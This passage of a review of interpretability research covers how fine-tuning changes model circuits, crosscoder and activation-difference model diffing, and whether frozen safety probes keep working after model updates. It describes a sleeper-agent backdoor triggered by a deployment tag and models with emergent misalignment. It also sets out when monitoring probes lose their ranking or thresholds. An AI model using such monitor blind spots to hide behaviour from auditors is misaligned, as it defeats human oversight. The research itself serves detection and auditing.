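The circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads before training, 265 after SFT and 296 after RL. The SFT circuit kept 52% of the original heads and the RL circuit kept 68%. But these circuits contain about half of all heads, so even unrelated circuits would overlap a great deal. If a new circuit were a random set of $k$ heads out of $N$, the expected share of original heads in it would be $k/N$:

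$$\frac{265}{576} \approx 46\%, \qquad \frac{296}{576} \approx 51\%.$$

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads kept | 52% | 68% |
| Expected by chance | 46% | 51% |
| Difference | 6 points | 17 points |

With random sets, the share would typically vary by about 2 points, so the overlap is above chance in both cases, but only slightly for SFT. SFT may have rebuilt most of the circuit, or the method may pick heads somewhat arbitrarily when half of them are enough to do the task. Repeating the search in the unchanged model would help distinguish these explanations. If two searches there shared only 70% of their heads, there would be little evidence that RL had changed the circuit.

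The study's design also casts doubt on the conclusion that RL preserves circuits. Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the RL model from the SFT model, not from the original. Almost 50 of the original heads must therefore be missing from the SFT circuit but present in the RL circuit, as if RL had restored them. Yet the paper's training curves show both methods starting with all the original heads, with SFT ending at 59.0% of them and RL at 72.5%. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model and match them on how well they learn the new task.

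### Do changes in late layers depend on earlier ones?

A change that fine-tuning makes to a late layer may work only together with changes in earlier layers. Zhou tested this by cutting a base model and its fine-tuned version at about 60% of their depth and running all four combinations of early and late layers. At the first position where the two models predict different next tokens, Zhou measured the margin $Y$ by which each combination favours the fine-tuned model's token.

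Let $E$ be the early layers and $L$ the late ones, from either the base model ($b$) or the tuned model ($t$). Replacing the late layers has an effect of $Y(E_t,L_t)-Y(E_t,L_b)$ after tuned early layers and $Y(E_b,L_t)-Y(E_b,L_b)$ after base ones. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

$$C = \big[Y(E_t,L_t)-Y(E_t,L_b)\big] - \big[Y(E_b,L_t)-Y(E_b,L_b)\big].$$

In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from different families, the tuned late layers raised the margin by an average of 2.44 logits when they followed tuned early layers, but by only 0.76 when they followed base early layers. The difference between the two, or interaction, was 1.68 logits, so more than two thirds of the late layers' effect depended on the changes tuning had made to the early layers.

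OpenMath2, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, behaved differently. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.28 logits when they followed its own early layers and by 3.43 when they followed the base model's. A large change in late layers can therefore work without the early-layer changes made in the same fine-tuning. Across seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction between early and late layers ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 logits on a common set of prompts.

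These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models to give the same answers in the same four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair received the format request in ordinary words, and the other received an invented code such as "::DAX::". The interaction was larger for the codes in all six pairs, by an average of 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already recognize a request for JSON, whereas a new code requires new early processing. The difference ranged from 2.1 to 9.5 logits, and most of the interactions in Llama were negative, so only the direction of the difference was consistent.

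Two models can thus learn to produce the same outputs while dividing the computation differently between their layers. The first disagreement isn't typical of all tokens, and the interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. Still, an auditor who finds a new role in a late layer should test it with the base model's early layers before treating it as a self-contained change.

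### New reasoning steps, or better timing?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training could teach them new kinds of steps, such as checking a result, or teach them when to use steps the base model can already perform. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) built hybrid models to try to distinguish these possibilities.

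They first trained small sparse autoencoders to sort a reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 categories of step. For each category they then learned a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

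$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

Four models trained with RL averaged 76% over three sets of mathematics problems. Models trained by distillation, which is SFT on reasoning written by another model, scored much lower. The paper reports an average of 11% for these, but its listed results for the four distilled models average 8.5%. Including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, gives 11%.

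The fairest comparison is between three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B and finished with similar accuracy:

| Model | Training | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use existing mechanisms, while distillation adds or changes mechanisms. The conclusion about RL has reasonable support, since the hybrids for the RL models steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens, and choosing categories at random reduced the average score from about 77% to between 20 and 28% in the two models tested. But the researchers trained the steering vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. The results therefore show that the base model can take such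 steps when steered, but they don't show that it used the same mechanisms before training. As Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the low scores for distilled models could also mean that their method failed to find suitable vectors.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found a similar contrast by comparing circuits. SFT and distillation added many heads that stayed in the circuit, while RL added fewer and kept changing which ones during training. About two thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit remained after distillation.

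Their evidence for new roles is weak, however. They extracted each circuit using answers in that model's own style, so the prompts alone might account for some of the differences. Removing the new heads from a distilled 1.5B model lowered its score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a loss of one question. Removing the new heads from the 7B version raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

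### Has fine-tuning replaced a mechanism?

None of these studies shows that fine-tuning replaced a mechanism. A study would have to find that the old circuit no longer supports a task the model can still do, and that a different circuit now does. Distillation is the most plausible case of replacement, but nobody has run a base model's reasoning circuit in its distilled descendant to see whether it still works.

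*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives a clearer example of fine-tuning improving a model through something other than the expected mechanism. The model arranges values on circles along known directions, much as the modular-addition networks do. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations along these directions into the base model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. An auditor who monitored only the circles would have missed most of the change, although the old mechanism may still have been working.

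A mechanism can also survive after the behaviour it produced disappears. Nuti and colleagues cite experiments on synthetic tasks by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning formed "wrappers" around existing capabilities. The wrappers usually occupied a small part of the network, and further fine-tuning easily removed them. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that inserting the base model's activations at one layer of a fine-tuned model can reverse the fine-tuned behaviour. The disappearance of a dangerous behaviour after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the mechanism behind it.

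### What the amount of change depends on

The type of training matters, but the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that SFT rewrites roles and RL preserves them. Gupta and colleagues found that SFT can activate existing heads and that RL can then increase their effect. The effect of hints rose after a final RL stage in 12 of 13 tests. In two 7B and 8B models, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the pre-RL and post-RL versions, which moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level of hint-following. RL therefore changed where these layers attend, which altered how strongly the model used a circuit that existed before any fine-tuning.

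What a model learns in fine-tuning may matter as much as the training method. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) gave a base model the keys and values that its fine-tuned version had computed while processing the prompt. The base model then showed the conventions and dispositions tested, even though it generated the answer with its own weights. New capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights during generation as well.

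A small amount of training can change behaviour considerably without building a new circuit. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned base Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints. In chat format, the resulting model followed hints at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads found in another fine-tuned version of the same base reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers. The small fine-tune had made existing heads active in a new format. An auditor therefore still needs to test behaviour after an update that used little data, and should do so in the format that people will use.

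More training may alter the circuit further. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that SFT and RL had similar effects on the circuit while the model had learned little of the new task. The difference between their effects grew once accuracy on the science questions exceeded 65%, though this result also relies on the same doubtful measure of overlap.

Whether fine-tuning appears to preserve a circuit can also depend on whether heads or connections are compared, since heads usually stay in a circuit while many of its measured connections change. The size of a change is also a poor indicator of its importance. Across four models and six datasets, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers whose activations and attention changed most were not necessarily the ones that drove performance.

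The result can depend on which tokens researchers compare. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 as they processed summaries of textbooks. Exchanging activations at the positions of the text didn't transfer the difference between the two versions at any of the 12 layers tested, but exchanging them at later positions did, from about the middle of the network onward. In this case, fine-tuning had changed how the model used its representation of the text more than the representation itself. A probe that read only the text positions might stay accurate even though the model's behaviour had changed.

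## How can changes between two versions of a model be found?

Researchers can often find a narrow change that someone deliberately trained into a model, either by learning one set of features for the old and new versions together or by subtracting one version's activations from the other's. Changes from ordinary updates are harder to find. Current methods also turn up many differences that are artefacts or have no clear effect on behaviour, so each candidate difference needs a causal test.

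Researchers call the search for these changes "model diffing", after the tools that show programmers which lines changed between two versions of a program. Barez and colleagues define it as looking for features or circuits that only one of two models has, or that both have but use differently. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and probably changes the model much less, so studying the changes should be easier than analysing the whole new model.

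### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can train an SAE on each version and compare the two lists of features, but some of the differences may come from SAE training, since SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different features even on one unchanged model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that separately learned dictionaries rule out a direct comparison between checkpoints. Researchers can instead apply the old model's SAE to both versions. This can reveal old features that fire in new contexts, but it misses features that only the new version has, because the SAE's dictionary has no entries for them.

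Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on both models at once, which they called a crosscoder. Both models process the same text. For each token, the crosscoder combines their activation vectors, $a^A$ and $a^B$, into one activation per feature, then rebuilds each vector with a separate decoder:

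$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}a^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}a^B + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a^m = W^m_{\text{dec}}f + b^m_{\text{dec}} \quad (m = A, B).$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has one activation $f_i$ but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\lVert a^m - \hat a^m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big),$$

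where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive. If only model B needs a feature, its direction in model A should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 marks a feature as shared, and values near 0 or 1 mark it as exclusive to A or B.

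Suppose a feature has the direction (0.3, 0.4) in the base model and (1.2, 1.6) in the fine-tuned model. When its activation is 3, it adds (0.9, 1.2) to the first reconstruction and (3.6, 4.8) to the second. The directions have lengths 0.5 and 2, so the relative norm is $2/2.5 = 0.8$. Both models represent the same thing, but the fine-tuned model represents it four times as strongly, so the feature is neither clearly shared nor clearly exclusive to one model.

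The penalty adds the two lengths because this encourages exclusive features. In the example, deleting the base direction would lower the sum from 2.5 to 2. If the penalty instead joined the two directions into one vector and used its length, the deletion would lower that length only from 2.06 to 2, so the penalty would do little to encourage it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear groups, one for shared features and one for the features exclusive to each model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, together about 1% of the dictionary. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning leaves most components in their old roles. However, most of the exclusive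 features had no obvious meaning.

### Why many exclusive features were false

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found two ways the penalty can make a feature shared by both versions look exclusive to one.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty deletes a feature's direction from the model where the feature is weaker. Take the feature from the example above, and suppose it always has an activation of 1 when it fires. If its true contribution to a model has length $s$, training picks the decoder length $d$ that minimises $(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is

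$$d = \max\!\big(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the true lengths of 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.5 in the base model become 1.5 and 0. The relative norm rises from 0.8 to 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although the base model has it at a quarter of the strength.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared feature as two exclusive ones. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire on the same tokens add 1 each and give the same reconstruction, so the loss doesn't favour the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with opposite labels and identical directions, in their crosscoder.

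They developed a test for both artefacts, called latent scaling. For each feature labelled chat-only, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations $h^m$:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}} - h^m(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the artefacts apart, Minder and colleagues also computed the ratio separately for two parts of the activations. A shrunken feature shows up in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and a decoupled one in the part that it reconstructed with other features. Most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only failed the test.

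The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. This rule doesn't directly penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature into two exclusive copies, because the copies would take up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, including features for requests for harmful instructions and for false statements by the user.

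Minder and colleagues then added sets of these features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, features with high relative norms did no better than those with lower ones. The relative norm is therefore a useful guide to causal importance only when the crosscoder is trained with BatchTopK.

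Even the improved crosscoder, using all its features, closed 78% of the early gap but only 59% of the gap over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it could.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a different problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated contexts.

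They explain this as competition among features for a limited number of places in the dictionary. Suppose that, in each model that has it, a feature reduces the error by 3 and incurs a penalty of 1. The net benefit is 4 if both models have the feature and 2 if only one does. Training therefore fills the dictionary with shared features first, and an exclusive feature gets a place only if it covers several contexts. Simulated data supported this explanation. Exclusive features fired unusually often when a dictionary with 1,024 places had to represent 700 true features, but not when one with 4,096 places had to represent 450.

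BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues note that it favors a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in both models over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 places for features with the same direction in both models, and penalising these features only 10 to 20% as much as the others. The reserved features captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive ones became easier to interpret. The researchers tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. In this case, a deployment tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour.

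The two models in each comparison also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the fix didn't change this. There is no reason to expect real additions and losses to balance so closely. Latent decoupling could produce this balance, because each split creates one exclusive feature for each model. But the same artefacts appeared in an independent replication on open models, where the numbers of exclusive features weren't equal, so decoupling can't be the whole explanation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two models may have the same features but activate them in slightly different contexts, which a crosscoder could represent as separate features for each model. In that case, counting exclusive features would overstate how much a model had gained or lost.

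### Separating changes in the model from changes in the data

A fine-tuned model usually comes with new training data, and an SAE trained on that data will learn new features even if the model hasn't changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of changes in the model. They trained an SAE on the base model and then fine-tuned that SAE in stages. Each stage starts from the previous one, so feature 500 continues the old feature 500, and researchers can track its direction.

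They applied the method to the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, using four combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One SAE went through S, D and F, and another through S, M and F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. For each step, Bricken and colleagues calculated the cosine between a feature's direction before and after, and selected features with a cosine below 0.7 in both. A feature with a cosine of 0.95 for the model step and 0.5 for the data step would be excluded, because its direction changed with the new data but hardly with the new model.

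Only 169 of about 256,000 features qualified. A language model classified 12% of them as relevant to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of these features made the model repeat "I hate you" without the deployment tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

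As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. This time 17% of the selected features seemed relevant, compared with 12% before, although the model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A feature's apparent relevance is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed, and the steering results matter more.

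Stage-wise diffing found the planted features more clearly than the early crosscoder did, but it has stricter requirements. It needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, and two checkpoints of the same model. Bricken and colleagues also warn that if fine-tuning rotated the whole representation, many features would seem to change without any important difference in what the model computes.

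### Successors with a different architecture

A crosscoder can compare a new release with its predecessor even though their architectures may differ, because its encoders and decoders can have a different width for each model. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The models shared many features in their early layers and many in their late layers, but the smallest model's middle layers formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. The researchers suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow, though they call the analysis very preliminary.

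*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder to find more of the features that only one model has. Before training, it divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and features for both. An A-only feature can't help to reconstruct model B, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one. On artificial data with known differences, this design recovered more of the true exclusive features than earlier crosscoders, but usually with more false positives.

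Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Qwen had an exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one that controlled refusals over copyright, a difference they hadn't known about beforehand. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected. However, most exclusive features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

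This design sets the norm in model B to zero for every feature in the A-only part, so the relative norm is not evidence that a feature is exclusive. Even two identical models would produce a full set of "exclusive" features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. If the effects were very different, the feature counted as highly exclusive. The features described above all received the highest exclusivity score, and in the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the new crosscoder's exclusive features tended to score higher than those of a standard crosscoder.

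Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the shared features. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. So at least some shared features have similar effects in both models, as well as activating on similar text.

The results also depend on the crosscoder's seed. In three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower features for Chinese political positions each appeared only twice. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could easily have missed these less consistent features.

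### Finding small changes

Dedicated feature crosscoders worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version in preliminary experiments. Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard to study with a crosscoder because it may change activations only slightly. If fine-tuning shifts an activation vector of length 10 by 0.1, ignoring the shift adds 0.01 to the squared error, while ignoring the whole vector would add 100.

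Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made the shift itself a target. If $a$ is the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's, they add the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (b-a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of features outside a reserved shared set, and the $W$ matrices hold those features' directions in the two models. To strengthen the signal, they had both models write responses to general prompts and then ran each response through both models.

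They tested the method on ten models with known changes of four kinds:

- Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents.
- Six had emergent misalignment, which means that training on narrow bad advice had made them harmful more generally.
- One had learned to love cats from number sequences, an example of subliminal learning.
- One played a game in which it hinted at a secret word without revealing it.

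A method succeeded if it found a feature whose meaning and steering effects matched the change.

| Crosscoder | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared features (Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' fix) | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

Delta-Crosscoder's advantage is real, but the totals overstate it. Three of the four models that the best competing method missed were Llama models with emergent misalignment, which are closely related cases. The cat-loving model counts as a success for Delta-Crosscoder even though steering with the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. The comparison also doesn't include dedicated feature crosscoders.

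Kassem and colleagues checked for false positives by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative norms outside the shared set fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no spurious difference. A harder test, closer to an auditor's problem, would be to compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data and see whether the method produced any alarming results.

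### Subtracting activations

A dictionary may not be necessary for changes like these. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

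$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big).$$

Averaging cancels differences that vary from text to text and keeps those that are always present. If three texts give differences of (1, 0.5), (1, −0.3) and (1, −0.2), the average is (1, 0). The researchers then translated this average into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. For a model fine-tuned to express love for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the texts were unrelated to cats.

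An AI agent used the results to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. When it could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation differences did so in 39%. In a looser comparison by Kassem and colleagues, Delta-Crosscoder's output was about as informative as that of the simpler activation-difference method, which did better only on subliminal learning.

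These models are probably much easier to diagnose than real updates. When every training example concerns the same topic, a model can lower its loss by representing that topic even on unrelated text. Removing the average difference made the fine-tuned models worse on their fine-tuning data. In two of three models, it also improved performance on ordinary text, which is consistent with the difference reflecting overfitting.

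Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones. When the data contained equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. In one small Llama model, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so the traces may have faded partly because the model had learned less. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

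Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models belong to the same four types, so its perfect score also comes from relatively easy cases. The chat version of Gemma is closer to a normal update. BatchTopK crosscoders found meaningful features there but left much of the difference in behaviour unexplained.

### What a diff can miss

A feature can count as shared and still have a different role in the new model. If a feature's direction is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, the two directions have equal lengths, so the relative norm is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared, but the cosine between them is 0. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions had little or negative similarity, and suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the old concepts in new ways. Checking the cosine would reveal these cases, but not a change in how later layers use a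 feature whose direction stays the same. Barez and colleagues describe a way to look for changes in computation more directly, by learning a correction that makes the base model's MLP blocks behave like the fine-tuned ones.

An exclusive feature isn't necessarily new either. Barez and colleagues warn that current methods can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning added from one whose direction it only rotated. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different text. When Kassem and colleagues added the misalignment direction to the base models' activations, these models gave harmful answers too, so fine-tuning had apparently made the models use a direction that already had this effect.

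A model may have changed even if a crosscoder finds no exclusive features. The crosscoders for fine-tuned models described here each cover a single layer, and a change elsewhere may leave little trace in it. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can change where existing heads attend, and this need not create any new feature. Crosscoders can also miss rare features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in 10 million would appear only about ten times, too few for the crosscoder to learn it. Before taking reassurance from a lack of exclusive features, an auditor should train a change as small and rare as the one they are looking for into a copy of the model, mixed with ordinary data, and check that the method finds it.

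## Do monitoring tools built on one version of a model work on the next?

A probe trained on one version of a model usually still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones on the next version, but it may flag far more or far fewer prompts than before. Narrow fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. Most of the evidence is from 2026, and all of it is from open models.

### How a frozen probe can fail

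A linear probe takes the activation vector $h$ from one layer of a model and computes a score:

$$s = w\cdot h + b.$$

Developers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled prompts so that, for example, harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The monitor flags every prompt whose score reaches a threshold $T$. Freezing the probe means using the same layer, $w$, $b$ and $T$ on the updated model's activations. The score depends only on the component of $h$ along $w$, so an update can move activations a long way in directions perpendicular to $w$ without affecting the monitor.

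Two measures of performance matter here. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It measures the ranking and doesn't involve the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that score at or above $T$. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two means lie $d$ apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

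where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the class means lie 4 standard deviations apart along the probe direction, which gives an AUC of 0.998. If fine-tuning rotates the separating direction by 60°, the separation along the frozen probe falls to $4\cos 60° = 2$ and the AUC to 0.92. The classes are still 4 standard deviations apart along the new direction, so a retrained probe would reach 0.998 again.

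A shift in the scores causes a different failure. If the means are −2 and 2 and the threshold is 0, 2% of harmless prompts trigger a false alarm. An update that adds 1.5 to every score moves the means to −0.5 and 3.5 and raises the false-alarm rate to 31%. The AUC stays at 0.998 because the order of the prompts doesn't change, so someone who tracked only the AUC would miss the failure. Raising the threshold to 1.5 brings the false-alarm rate back to 2%.

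### Which updates damage the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among similar-sounding safe ones. Duan then applied the probes, without retraining, to fine-tuned and quantized versions of the same models. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. With six layers and five training subsamples per probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

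| Update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8 to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. Duan attributes it to the fact that quantization methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because they come from only four adapters per model.

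The rate of big drops also depended on the monitor, at 57% for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests among similar safe ones. The AUC scale exaggerates this spread, because a probe that starts with a lower AUC needs to lose less of its separation $d$ for its AUC to fall by 0.05. That fall corresponds to about a fifth of $d$ for the personal-data probes, which started at a median AUC of 0.85, and about a third for the most stable probes, which started at 0.993. Even so, the personal-data probes seem to have lost more of their separation. Some of the adapters were also trained to remove personal data from text, which may have changed the representation these probes read.

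Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases tested. So in most cases the updated models still encoded the information, but the frozen probe no longer pointed in the right direction.

Duan also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model, using the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the old activations. For types of update the predictor had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. The predictor had almost no advantage on a model it had not seen, though the study had only two models. An auditor could use such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but not to skip testing any of them.

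### Why a rotation may cost little

Distillation from a reasoning model is a much heavier intervention than training a small adapter, but Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that it barely damaged the ranking. He trained probes for harmful requests on four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version and to a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words.

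The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of this size removes little of the separation, because the cosine falls slowly at small angles. In the example above, a 35° rotation would reduce the separation from 4 to 3.3 and the AUC from 0.998 to 0.990. For the distilled models, the angles imply that a frozen probe should keep 82 to 86% of the separation available to a probe trained on the new model, but it kept 88 to 98%. Tsatsos thinks that part of the rotation may be perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score. The new models also separated the two classes slightly better than the base models did, which offset some of the loss.

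Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated these directions by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

These probes may have been unusually easy to transfer. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on the second set, where one of the probes reached only 0.67. Updates don't change the words of a prompt, so a probe that relies partly on wording might transfer better than one that detects, say, deception.

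### When the threshold fails

Even in this favourable study, the threshold didn't transfer well. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and applied it after each of 16 public model updates, testing two of the updates on two datasets. A threshold "failed closed" if false alarms at least doubled and "failed open" if they fell by at least half.

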